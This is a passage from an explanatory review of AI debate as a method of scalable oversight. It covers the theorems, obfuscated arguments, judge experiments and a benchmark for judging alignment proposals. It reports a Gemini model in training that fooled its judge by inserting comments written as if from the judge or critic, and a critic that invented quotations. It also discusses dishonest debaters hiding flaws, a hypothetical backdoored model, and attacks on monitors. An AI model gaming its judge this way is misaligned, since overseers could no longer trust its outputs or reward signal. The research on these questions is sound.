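Buhl and colleagues also hope that the tools for showing that an agent has explored enough could find situations in which it would behave badly. Developers could then train it on those situations before deployment. They also think it plausible that judges make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, in which case the remaining errors would be harmless. They are "far from confident" that these techniques will work. The lie detector example gives a reason to doubt that the worst errors are the easiest to notice. A detector that fails only on more capable models could be dangerous, and the failure could be very hard to recognise.

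The guarantee for the version of debate in the sketch is an average over many questions, so it allows failures on a few of them. Work by Li and colleagues (2026) gives a guarantee for each question separately, as a one-off decision requires. This guarantee applies only to arguments that aren't too sensitive to small errors, and it still assumes the human judges the final sub-claim correctly.

In 2026, Bowkis and colleagues, three of whom also wrote the sketch, considered the decision to deploy. They concluded that existing forms of debate aren't suited to judging an overall safety assessment, because it combines many pieces of evidence that may share the same weakness. Suppose that four experiments support the lie detector, and that each result is three times as likely if the detector works as if it doesn't. If the odds start out even, four independent results raise them to 3^4 = 81 to 1,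 a probability of about 99%. If all four results depend on the same assumption about how models represent lies, together they may be little stronger than one result, which gives odds of 3 to 1, a probability of 75%.

A critic that challenges the experiments one at a time might find nothing wrong with any of them. Irving and colleagues anticipated this difficulty in 2018 and suggested that one debater summarise all the evidence and the other challenge any part of the summary, including how it weighs the evidence. This works perfectly if the considerations simply add up, but they weren't sure it works otherwise. In the lie-detector debate, the critic could dispute that the four experiments are independent, and the judge would then have to estimate how much they overlap, which is another bare judgment.

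Bowkis and colleagues suggest reducing the amount of evidence instead. An agent would periodically condense a large body of research into a few new studies, which people could check carefully. The agent's score would depend on how well a second agent could predict the original conclusions from the new studies alone. But if the original papers share a mistaken assumption, the first agent can earn a high score by reproducing their mistakes.

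## Do debate's mathematical guarantees cover open-ended research claims?

The hope that honest debaters will win comes partly from a theorem about idealised debates. Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a simple computer program and found that, if both debaters played perfectly, a debate could settle far harder questions than the program could answer by itself. They call this an analogy, and later theorists have tried to bring it closer to real AIs and judges.

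### A weak judge with strong debaters

A judge who works alone can settle only problems in P, which are quick to solve. With one AI to propose answers, she can also settle problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check. But some true answers have no short proof. For example, to show that a move in a board game wins, a player needs a good reply to everything the opponent might do for the rest of the game. Adding a second AI that can object lets the judge settle problems one level harder, and each further round adds another level.

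If the number of rounds can grow with the length of the question, debate can settle any problem in a class called PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve, given unlimited time, using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Most computer scientists believe PSPACE contains many problems outside NP.

Counting prime numbers is a simple example. There are 82,025 primes below 2^20, which is about a million. Suppose a debater called Alice says there are 82,026. She must also give counts for the lower and upper halves of the range, and these must add up to her total. At least one of the counts is therefore wrong, and her opponent, Bob, points to a wrong one. They then split that half in the same way, and after 20 halvings only one number is left. The judge tests whether it is prime, so she does 20 additions and one test instead of about a million tests.

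An argument can work the same way. Suppose a proposer's claim rests on ten sub-claims, each of those rests on ten more, and so on for six levels, ending in a million "leaf" claims, each simple enough for the judge to check directly. Suppose also that every claim above the leaves is true exactly when all ten claims directly beneath it are true. If the top claim is false, at least one of its ten sub-claims is false, and the critic picks a false one. The critic does the same at each level and reaches a false leaf after six choices. If the top claim is true, all the leaves are true, so the critic loses whichever path it takes.

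The judge gets the right answer in both cases without reading the other 999,999 leaves. If exactly one leaf were false and she had no critic, she would need about 500,000 random checks on average to find it.

### Applying the theorem to a research agenda

The theorem applies only if the question is precisely stated, the judgments at the leaves are correct, both debaters play optimally, and claims break down into simpler ones. A debate about the claim "this research agenda will scale to superhuman systems" would have to meet all four conditions.

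The question isn't precise, because two people could agree on every experimental result and still disagree about whether the agenda had "scaled". The debaters could instead argue about a narrower claim, for instance that a method will catch 90% of a particular model's lies on a particular test. But someone then has to decide whether the narrower claim answers the question the company cares about.

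The judge can check leaves about past experiments. For leaves about future models, as in the lie-detector debate, she can only estimate.

Optimal play means that each debater finds the best possible argument, not just the best one it thinks of. In research, the decisive objection may depend on a concept that neither AI has. Irving and colleagues accept that no practical system will play optimally. They hope that debaters that come close will still try to be honest, but say this hope is "far from a solid argument".

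The claim may not break down well into parts either. A forecast about a research agenda has many uncertain steps, and Irving and colleagues found that their method fails for simulations that involve chance. A dishonest debater can choose each random event so that every step looks plausible but the outcome as a whole is very unlikely. Suppose a forecast has ten steps, each with a 70% chance given the ones before it. A critic who attacks any single step will probably lose, but the chance that all ten happen is 0.7^10, or about 3%. Debaters could argue about the combined probability instead, but then the judge has to assess the whole forecast.

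A claim about the number in a log meets these conditions well, but the claim about the agenda doesn't fully meet any of them. The theorem therefore gives little reason to trust a verdict on the agenda claim.

### A judge who is right 99% of the time

Even small errors at the leaves can undo the guarantee. Suppose the judge is wrong about 1% of the million leaves, or 10,000 of them. If the proposer's claim is true, a dishonest critic needs only one true leaf that she would reject, and it can choose a path that ends there. If the claim is false, a dishonest proposer can try to arrange its argument so that she would accept the false parts.

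A judge's random mistakes matter much less than her systematic ones, because debaters can't aim for mistakes that nobody can predict. AIs that train on thousands of her verdicts can learn where she reliably goes wrong and exploit it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' biases can produce systematic errors. In an online discussion of debate theory, one participant mentioned a relevant bias: people love to be optimistic that new safety schemes might work.

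Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, looks for rules that can cope with some of these mistakes. Irving assumes that people are wrong about some unknown fraction ε of the questions they might face. The debate should then detect whether errors on that fraction could reverse the answer, and report uncertainty if they could. In the tree of a million leaves, one wrong leaf is enough to reverse the answer, so these rules would report uncertainty for almost any realistic ε. Dai asked how anyone would choose ε. If people set it too low, the debate will report unjustified confidence.

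### Flaws that neither debater can find

Debate can also fail when the judge makes no mistakes. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate Update* (2020) reported that in debates between people, a dishonest debater could often make an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this an obfuscated argument and had no fix for it.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, illustrate the problem using a large number N that is the product of two secret primes. A fast test can show that N isn't prime without revealing its factors, and nobody knows a fast general way for an ordinary computer to find them. A dishonest debater claims that N is prime, splits the numbers between 1 and N into ranges, and says of each range that it contains no factor. The opponent knows that at least one of these statements is false but has to guess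 which. The first debater keeps splitting whichever range the opponent picks, and the debate almost certainly ends at a number that isn't a factor.

Safety claims can have the same form. Suppose an AI claims that a model has no backdoor, meaning that no input triggers hidden bad behaviour. The AI sorts all possible inputs by language, topic and length, and says that each group is safe. The critic may have good evidence that a backdoor exists, such as signs of tampering in the training records, but no idea what triggers it.

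In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike replies that people could learn how the test for primes works and accept its result as evidence. Similarly, the critic could show the judge the training records instead of searching for the trigger. Leike thinks the harder case is a model with a reliable "intuition" that it can't justify. For example, it might write code that works only if N is prime, without giving evidence that N is prime. His rule is to discard whatever lacks evidence, so people would throw the code away whether the model was right or trying to plant a bug, and they might have to do such tasks themselves.

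This reply works when the judge can see that evidence is missing. But in an obfuscated argument, every step she checks looks plausible. She can't tell it from a sound argument of the same length unless someone offers separate evidence that it is wrong. If she rejected every long argument that might contain a hidden flaw, she would reject a lot of good research too.

### Writing out the whole argument

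One way to prevent obfuscation is to make the debater write down every step. In the 2018 theorem, an honest debater may need an exponential amount of computing power, which no real AI has. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes rules under which an honest debater needs only a realistic amount, even against an opponent with unlimited power. The first debater writes out its complete reasoning, the second points to one alleged mistake, and the judge checks only that step. The number of human judgments stays the same no matter how long the reasoning is.

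The paper's example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. The first AI has to exclude any study with a clear flaw in its methods, and for one study it predicts that three quarters of human raters would see such a flaw. If the second AI objects, real raters judge the study, and the first AI wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to three quarters. The raters don't have to agree, as long as the AI predicts how they will divide.

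If human judgments are uncertain in this way, the theorem also requires that small changes in those judgments have a limited effect on the result. When the chance of a "yes" to each question put to people changes by at most δ, the chance that the whole procedure gives a particular answer must change by at most Kδ, for some modest number K. If K is 2, a change of one percentage point in the individual judgments shifts that chance by at most two points. If K is 100, the same change could reverse the result.

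The number of judgments is "constant" in the sense that it doesn't depend on the length of the argument, but it grows with K². With the constants in the published proof, a single disputed step would need millions of ratings even if K were 1. A practical version could probably use far fewer, because a proof only has to show that some constant works.

The larger limitation is that the guarantees require a complete argument that people could confirm by reading all of it carefully. An AI could write such an argument for the caffeine review, but nobody knows what one would contain for the claim that an agenda will scale to superhuman systems. The paper also leaves open what happens when the human judgments are wrong on some questions.

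### Estimating where the flaw might be

In prover-estimator debate, the version that Buhl and colleagues used in their safety case sketch, the prover splits its claim into sub-claims. The estimator says how likely each one is to be true, but doesn't have to find the false one. The prover then picks a sub-claim whose estimate it thinks is wrong and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen sub-claim until they reach a question for the human judge, so the debate doesn't require the whole argument.

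Suppose the prover offers ten sub-claims, and both debaters know that exactly one is false but not which. The estimator can give each a 90% chance of being true and also say that they can't all be true. If the prover attacks one of these estimates at random, it will probably pick a true sub-claim, for which 90% is only slightly too low. If it hides the flaw again at the next level, the estimate will be off by about one percentage point. A prover that can't find the flaw in its own argument therefore has no good way to win.

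Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover in this game can beat any estimator if it can answer all its own sub-claims and its argument is "stable". They also prove that every dishonest prover loses on average to some estimator that doesn't need much more computing power. The second result holds even for unstable arguments.

Stability means that small doubts about the sub-claims can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If each sub-claim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a chance ρε of being wrong, where ρ is a fairly small number. Suppose 60 out of 90 studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that most studies support it. At least 15 of the 60, or a quarter, would have to be wrong for the claim to fail, so ρ = 4. If each of the 60 has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that the conclusion is wrong is at most 20%, however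 the errors are correlated.

If a conclusion needs ten sub-claims to be true, ρ is 10, and the same 5% doubts could add up to 50%. The number of debates developers must run in training to get a useful signal also grows with ρ, roughly as ρ^d, where d is the number of levels. With six levels, that is about 4,000 debates if ρ = 4 and a million if ρ = 10. The new rules therefore don't help with the tree of a million leaves, in which every claim must be true.

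Many safety arguments look more like that tree than like the drug studies. The earlier case for the lie detector, for example, failed if any one of its five sub-claims was false. An agenda with several independent ways to succeed would be more stable, though people would have to judge how independent those ways were.

An honest prover will lose if it has only unstable arguments, even when it is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as erring on the side of safety, because their rules can't distinguish true claims from false ones in such cases. That makes sense for deciding whether to deploy a model, but it is less reassuring when a company is choosing between research agendas, because it could abandon the best one for lack of a stable argument.

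The bound on the estimator's computing power includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims at each step. For ten sub-claims that is about a billion, so each step has to involve few sub-claims. The proof also shows only that a good estimator exists. Its procedure for constructing one needs the correct answers, so developers would have to hope that training finds one without them.

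The first version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which caused an error in its main theorem. Three researchers found and fixed the error and are now co-authors. In an online discussion, one commenter was very impressed by the technical work but didn't think it should change many minds about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. People who replied suggested that debate's usefulness in practice would depend on the cost of training with it.

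### How much human input does debate need?

In theory, a judge has to read very little of a debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how many bits (single yes-or-no values) the judge must look at. For every problem in a slightly extended version of PSPACE, that number grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. The paper puts it at around 20 for an input of a million bits.

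Most of those bits only specify where the judge should look. Suppose Alice writes out a calculation with a million simple steps, and Bob points to one he says is wrong. The judge needs about 20 bits to read the location, since 2^20 is about a million. She then reads three more bits for the step's result and its two inputs. Each step is so simple that she can see at once whether it is right.

The result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who follows a fixed rule. The paper lists human value judgments as an open problem, along with whether debates between real language models need so little reading. In a debate about a research agenda, Bob might lead the judge to the disputed step just as quickly. But that step could be whether a trend will continue in models nobody has built, and the twenty bits it takes to find that question wouldn't help her answer it.

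Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, ask whether the second AI is necessary. They point out that debate needs two equally capable AIs, one of them truthful, which may be unrealistic. A judge can work with a single untrusted AI if the conclusion stays the same when a small fraction ε of the human answers are wrong, because she can then spot-check the answers instead of relying on a critic to find the wrong one. In one version, the number of checks grows in proportion to 1/ε, so a conclusion that can survive errors in 1% of the answers needs a hundred checks, up to a constant factor.

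Chen and colleagues think this condition is natural, because people make mistakes and a conclusion that a few mistakes could reverse doesn't mean much. They suggest rephrasing questions or taking the majority answer of several people, though neither would correct a shared misconception. Like the conditions for the caffeine review and prover-estimator debate, theirs excludes arguments that depend too heavily on a few judgments.

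### Questions that aren't formal problems

A more basic objection is that PSPACE is a class of mathematical problems, while many research questions have no formal statement. Nayebi (2025) says in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* that the interactive proof methods debate draws on apply to mathematically precise problems. He adds that doubly-efficient debate leaves out cases where an AI finds a good strategy but can't produce a reasonably short argument that people could check. He thinks debate's need for correct and unbiased human judgments limits it further.

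*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* partly answers the first point. For precisely defined problems, a single powerful AI can already convince a weak judge of anything in PSPACE. That result no longer holds if some steps depend on human judgment, which the theory treats as a black box. Adding a second debater avoids this problem. The instructions can also be in ordinary language. In the caffeine example, nobody has to define "clear methodological flaw" because the theory takes the raters' answers as given.

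But this changes what the theorem guarantees. If everything works, the debate gives the answer people would have reached by following the whole procedure themselves. Irving treats the claim that this answer is safe to act on as a separate one. People have good reasons to trust the procedure for the caffeine review, because researchers have used similar methods many times and seen some of the results hold up. Nobody has a tested procedure for deciding whether a research agenda will work on superhuman systems. A perfect debate could reproduce what careful experts would conclude after years of reading, and that conclusion could still be wrong.

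Irving and colleagues raised a similar concern in 2018, writing that their result might not hold if AIs need powerful but informal reasoning, or if people can't formalise their criteria for judging. Both conditions seem likely when the debate is about a research agenda. Debate may still work on such questions, since people often settle informal disputes by arguing, but the theorem can't be the reason for trusting a debate's outcome.

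### What an idealised guarantee is good for

Defenders of this work don't claim that a theorem alone can show that an AI is safe. Buhl and colleagues use "asymptotic guarantee" to mean an argument that good enough performance in training implies approximate alignment, and they would combine it with other evidence, such as tests of the AI's behaviour and studies of its internal workings. If these arguments fail for different reasons, together they could make a decent case despite their flaws. Tests on today's models may provide too little evidence about much more capable ones, and a full mathematical proof of safety may be too hard to produce.

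A theorem can also show that a set of debate rules would fail even with a perfect judge. Under the original rules, a dishonest debater can hide a flaw that neither side can find, and better-trained judges wouldn't fix that. Developers can learn this before they spend money on training. The newer theorems also give developers specific conditions to test, such as whether typical safety arguments are stable. Buhl and colleagues add that understanding these methods better will help people evaluate the alignment solutions that AIs propose.

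Brown-Cohen and colleagues also recommend, based on their 2025 theorem, giving the two debaters different roles and asking for explicit probabilities. If developers can't find stable arguments that the AIs can support, the prover's average reward should fall below a known threshold, which would warn developers that training hadn't worked.

They also suggest splitting the claims in a debate by type. Debaters could give machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims, where a single error matters, and use prover-estimator debate for claims that depend on a lot of noisy evidence. They call it an "optimistic hope" that all the important problems fit one type or the other. The claim that an agenda will scale to superhuman systems may fit neither, because it has no formal statement and could still fail if a single assumption is wrong.

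## Does debate help judges reach the truth in experiments?

Where debate's theorems don't apply, experiments are the next best evidence about whether it works. In most experiments, researchers take questions with known answers, have two debaters argue for different answers, and count how often a judge picks the right one. They usually compare the result with "consultancy", in which the judge questions a single adviser. The researchers tell this adviser which answer to defend, and half the time that answer is wrong.

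Consultancy is a pessimistic baseline. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a worst case of training on human feedback. If debate beats consultancy, an opponent gives the judge some protection against a dishonest adviser, but the judge might have done just as well alone or with an ordinary assistant that says what it thinks is true.

### Early experiments with hidden stories

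Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people, many of them from a university debate team, to argue about science-fiction stories that the judge couldn't read. Debaters could reveal short passages, which the software marked as genuine. Judges chose the correct answer from two options in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. When GPT-4 argued instead of people, debate had no advantage over consultancy.

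Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found that debate between AI models clearly helped judges on the same kind of question. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no help. AI judges were right 76%, 54% and 48% of the time, respectively. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did.

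In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael said the consultancy half of that result had a problem, because the AI judge believed the lone adviser about 90% of the time. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) repeated the comparison with a better-calibrated judge and debaters trained to win. The same pattern appeared, and training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points.

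Debate may have helped in these experiments mainly by showing the judge the right passage. Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to cases where debaters can show verified evidence, since otherwise the debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story. In 2024, a Google DeepMind team also tested debate on maths, coding and logic problems that weaker AI judges could see in full. Debate still beat consultancy, but it didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

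### People who start out wrong

A judge who gives the right answer after a debate may have known it already. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, therefore asked judges for an answer before and after the debate. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false statement, about ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about. For example, someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed is likely to believe that US policy on them in the 1970s was about exploratory research, when it restricted an existing market. About half the judges started with a false general belief of this kind. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated, each arguing for one of the two statements, in three turns of up to 100 words each.

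The human experiments had 507 participants. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy with consultancy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a statistically insignificant change. The comparison may overstate the benefit of debate, because the debate group started well below the 50% that guessing would give. If some of those judges guessed again, the group's accuracy would have risen even if they had learned nothing. But another group, who read debates before discussing them with other people, started at 52.0% and reached 63.0%. A low starting point can't explain that gain, though the gain wasn't significant after correction for multiple tests.

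Debate therefore probably did help these judges, though they still got about four in ten answers wrong. Judges who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges. Combining several people's answers in a confidence-weighted vote gave an accuracy of 65.3%. Discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before it and 62.2% after.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether a debate about one question helped people answer another on the same topic. Accuracy on the second question was 58.4%, not significantly better than chance. The researchers took this as a sign that the benefit transfers, but the evidence is weak.

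### Contested claims about COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on COVID-19, a subject on which many people already had strong views. They asked 34 people who accepted the scientific consensus and 34 sceptics to judge 121 factual claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical ones. Copies of GPT-4o argued each side and could cite reference sources. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with consultancy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%.

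Consultancy did badly because human judges gave up correct answers. When a judge was right at first and the consultant argued for the wrong answer, the judge stayed with the right answer only about half the time. Judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancies, compared with 8.6% of debates.

Debate's lead over consultancy was about 15 points for the mainstream group and under 5 points, which was not statistically significant, for the sceptics. Debate itself improved accuracy by about 7 points in both groups. Its lead differed because consultancy made the mainstream group less accurate and the sceptics more accurate. Rahman and colleagues' conference version adds claims about climate change and reports that debate led by 4–10% across the two subjects.

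The study is a weaker test of strong prior beliefs than it sounds. Before the debates, the sceptics were right 62.0% of the time and the mainstream group 64.2%, so their general views on COVID-19 had little effect on how they judged these particular claims. The false beliefs in Carro's experiment supported the wrong answer more directly, which is closer to the position of a researcher judging an agenda built on assumptions she rejects.

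### Why the same debates helped one AI judge and misled another

Carro and colleagues also gave their debates to AI judges. The table lists how often six of these judges were right when the researchers hadn't told them what to believe.

| AI judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
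| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Chance may explain part of the contrast between GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5.2's gain is barely statistically significant (p = 0.044), and Claude Sonnet 4's loss falls just short of significance (p = 0.068). The collapse of Gemma, a small open model, is too large to attribute to chance.

One of two explanations Carro and colleagues offer is that debate helps most when it tells the judge something new, and human judges had more to learn than the larger models. Those models had probably seen most of these facts in training, so they had little to learn from the argument for the true answer, and half of what they read was a skilled argument for the false one.

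Their other explanation is that debate works best when the debaters are more capable than the judge, but not by too much. Claude Sonnet 4 may be too close to Claude Opus 4.5 to benefit, and Gemma may be too weak to follow the arguments. They call this tentative because they didn't vary the gap themselves. The explanation also fits two results poorly. GPT-5.2 is newer and generally stronger than Claude Sonnet 4, so it should have gained less, and human non-experts clearly benefited even though their gap with the debaters was presumably the largest. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy also fell after consultancy, from 84.4% to 76.6%, so it may simply give up correct answers too easily, whether or not an opponent is there to defend them.

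In another test, the researchers instructed AI judges to hold either the true or the false general belief about a topic. Debate pushed Claude Sonnet 4 further towards the belief it had been given. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with the true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with the false one. Also with the false belief, GPT-5.2, which had benefited from debate before, fell from 16.7% to 5.6%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2%.

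Telling a model to take a viewpoint is an imperfect substitute for using a judge who holds it. The judges had to answer from their assigned viewpoint but revise it if the debate gave them strong reasons, and Carro and colleagues say the models may have interpreted these instructions as contradictory. Rahman and colleagues got a much better result when they gave GPT-4o judges personas based on the beliefs and backgrounds of their human participants. Those judges were right after 78.5% of debates, compared with 69.8% for GPT-4o without a persona and 70.1% for the human participants.

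Adding more AI judges didn't reliably help either. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, minority judges that were right gave in during discussion 16.5% of the time, while minority judges that were wrong switched to the right answer only 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed models and personas, those that were right gave in 11.1% of the time and those that were wrong switched 27.8% of the time. If a company had copies of one model review its alignment research, some copies could therefore drop correct objections during discussion.

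### When the judge can see the whole problem

All the experiments described so far assigned one debater a false answer. An AI that proposes research would choose what to propose and make its own mistakes. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) came closer to this. A proposer wrote its own solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a critic could agree or disagree with it. The judge, a weaker model, saw the whole task and the solution. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

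Judges were scored separately on correct and incorrect solutions, and the two scores were averaged so that a judge couldn't do well by approving everything. Debate improved the average by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of debaters and judge, and made no difference in the other two. Where it helped, judges approved fewer incorrect solutions and rejected correct ones about as often as they did without debate.

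Elasky and colleagues found two conditions that separated the successes from the failures:

- The critic had to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones.
- The judge had to check the critic's points for itself.

In one failed pairing, the judge worked through the solution itself in 67–82% of the reviewed correct verdicts when there was no critic, but in only 16–31% when there was one. With a critic, the judge treated the critic's opinion as testimony to summarise. Both conditions held in all three successful pairings and failed in the other two, so these five pairings can't show which condition matters more.

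These results also bear on Leike's argument that evaluation is easier than generation. In all five pairings, the stronger model was better at checking solutions than at producing them, yet debate helped in only three. Debate's success depended on whether the critic had information the judge lacked and could get the judge to use it.

Almost all the benefit in these experiments came from the critic's first statement, an independent review. In the successful pairings, verdicts with and without the later rebuttals agreed in 94–99% of cases. Irving and colleagues had hoped that a long exchange would narrow a dispute to one small point, and longer exchanges might still matter more for problems too large for one critique.

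A developer could test for both conditions before relying on debate, as Elasky and colleagues recommend. But for alignment research, measuring whether the critic judges better than the person would require proposals that somebody already knows to be good or bad.

### What happens when models train to win

Most of these experiments used models that had never been trained to debate, although debate was originally proposed as a training method. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on competition-style maths problems. A weaker Gemini model, kept fixed during training, provided the reward by judging whether the final answer was correct. The researchers had the true answers but used them only to measure the results.

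Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. It inserted comments written as if the judge or the critic had made them, and 30% of the way through training it did this in about 90% of its solutions. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. When the same model also trained as a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap:

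(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) ≈ 0.45

A two-point gain is small, and Kenton and colleagues think it matters more that accuracy stayed near its peak. On tasks without an answer key, developers can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so they don't know when to stop training.

They had to limit how much the critic wrote to get this result. In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote at length and won almost every debate. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they also left less room to explain subtle errors, which could be a serious restriction in a dispute about a research agenda. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably produce critics that exploit the judge unless developers limit the players in some way.

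Even with a limit, versions of the critic that were told to confirm correct solutions still learned to look for faults, because the critic got more reward whenever the judge rejected a solution. With a deliberately weakened judge, it invented quotations from the solution. In a separate test, a critic rewarded for convincing the judge of the true verdict improved only slowly. It learned to recognise the right verdict more easily than to persuade the judge.

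Arcadia Alignment, a research group, approximated training with less compute by generating many solutions and critiques for each question and selecting the ones that did best with the judge. Adding a critic generally made the selected solutions more accurate on coding, logic and formal proof problems, whereas Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that a critic that didn't train alongside the proposer was no better than no critic. Selecting the most persuasive critiques made no measurable difference in Arcadia's experiments. Arcadia suggests that its selection may have been too weak to reveal the benefits of a stronger critic, and it used few questions.

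### From known answers to research strategy

The experiments differ in how closely they resemble judging a research proposal.

| Experiment | Source of the right answer | What the debaters could show the judge | Where the wrong answers came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues; Khan and colleagues | Readers of the story | Verified quotes from a hidden text | Assigned by the researchers |
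| Rahman and colleagues | Expert checks against journal articles | Citations to reference sources | Assigned by the researchers |
| Carro and colleagues | The researchers, without outside expert checks | Arguments only | Assigned by the researchers |
| Elasky and colleagues | Program tests and puzzle solutions | Errors in work the judge could see | The proposer's own mistakes |
| Kenton and colleagues | Reference answers | Errors in work the judge could see | The proposer's own mistakes |

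Experiments on questions with known answers show that an opponent or critic can improve a judge's verdicts, sometimes even when nothing is hidden from her. The benefit is most reliable when the debaters can show her evidence she lacks. It is much less reliable for AI judges that work from their own knowledge. This is a problem for training, where AI judges would have to give most of the verdicts.

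The programming and maths experiments most resemble judging a proposal, because the proposer writes its own answer and the judge can read all of it. But a critic can refute a program by naming an input on which it fails. The critic in the lie-detector debate couldn't test a model that didn't exist yet in this way, and none of these experiments measured whether debate improves a judge's estimates when the critic has no such test.

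The missing answer key is also why researchers haven't tested the case they care about most. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post about the programming and logic experiments, names research proposals and experimental plans as the long-term target. The team started with programming and logic because it couldn't have checked whether the judge's verdicts on proposals were right.

When a debate question has no known correct answer, researchers can measure whether judges were persuaded, but not whether they got closer to the truth. In *This House Debates AI* (2026), a language model won 51.2% of its formal debates against people. Raters generally scored it higher than the humans on clarity and confidence, but no higher on most measures of substance, such as evidence and originality. The raters' own opinions tended to move towards whichever side they thought had won.

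In an earlier study of subjective questions, Carro, Mester and colleagues found that AI debaters were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed (*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, 2025). If this also holds for research strategy, AIs that choose their own side will have an advantage when they argue for what they believe. This would help the judge only if the AIs' beliefs about alignment were sound.

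Arcadia Alignment worries that on hard-to-verify questions, training will make models more compelling faster than it makes them more accurate. Kenton and colleagues could check for this on maths problems by comparing the judge's verdicts with the reference answers. A company that trained its AIs on debates about research agendas would have no reference answers, so it would see only that the judge was increasingly convinced.

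## How well do researchers and AI models judge alignment proposals today?

Even without an answer key, researchers can measure how often judges agree with one another. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a benchmark Anthropic published in August 2026, does this for AI safety research proposals. It tests how often an AI model prefers the same proposal as an experienced researcher.

### How TASTE works

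Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the proposals. Baig and colleagues gave it 93 projects that people had pitched to Anthropic's fellowship programme, and it worked out what question might have prompted each one. It then wrote new proposals for such questions. Several rounds of selection left 135 short proposals, three for each of 45 questions. Each described an empirical project that two people could finish in roughly four months. One would test whether an AI can attack a monitoring system more successfully after reading transcripts of its own earlier interactions with that system.

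Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals, with four researchers working on each question. A score of 1 meant typical language-model output, and 5 meant the level of a full-time alignment researcher. Only 20 of the 1,071 scores were 5s. The researchers also rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. They had about ten minutes per proposal, including four minutes for discussion.

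Baig and colleagues built the benchmark from pairs of proposals that one researcher, after discussion, had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence about both. That researcher's preference counted as the correct answer. No proposal could appear more than ten times, which left 92 pairs. To estimate human performance, they compared these answers with scores from researchers who had judged the same proposals but hadn't discussed them with the first researcher. Those scores agreed with the answers 77% of the time, compared with 60% for the best AI model, Claude Fable 5.

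### What discussion did to agreement

Before the discussions, researchers from different pairs agreed on the better of two proposals only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues report that agreement rose to 68% after discussion when they counted only strongly confident judgments. Their figures for each confidence level, with the number of comparisons in brackets, suggest that discussion by itself did little to raise agreement.

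| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% (109) | 46% (91) |
| Medium | 49% (149) | 42% (136) |
| Strong | 59% (70) | 68% (58) |
| All | 53% (328) | 49% (285) |

Agreement rose only for judgments that researchers felt sure about. Perhaps discussion mainly helped them recognise which of their judgments other people would share. However, the rise from 59% to 68% could be chance, because there were so few comparisons. Averaging the two partners' original scores gave 57%, so discussion may have added something that averaging doesn't. But rereading the proposals and revising the scores without a partner might have helped as much, and no group did that.

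Discussion can fix some disagreements more easily than others. Baig and colleagues had an AI read the transcripts and classify 129 disagreements between researchers. In about a third, a researcher had misread the proposal or didn't know about earlier work, or both found the text confusing. In 44%, the researchers expected different results or weighed qualities such as importance and novelty differently.

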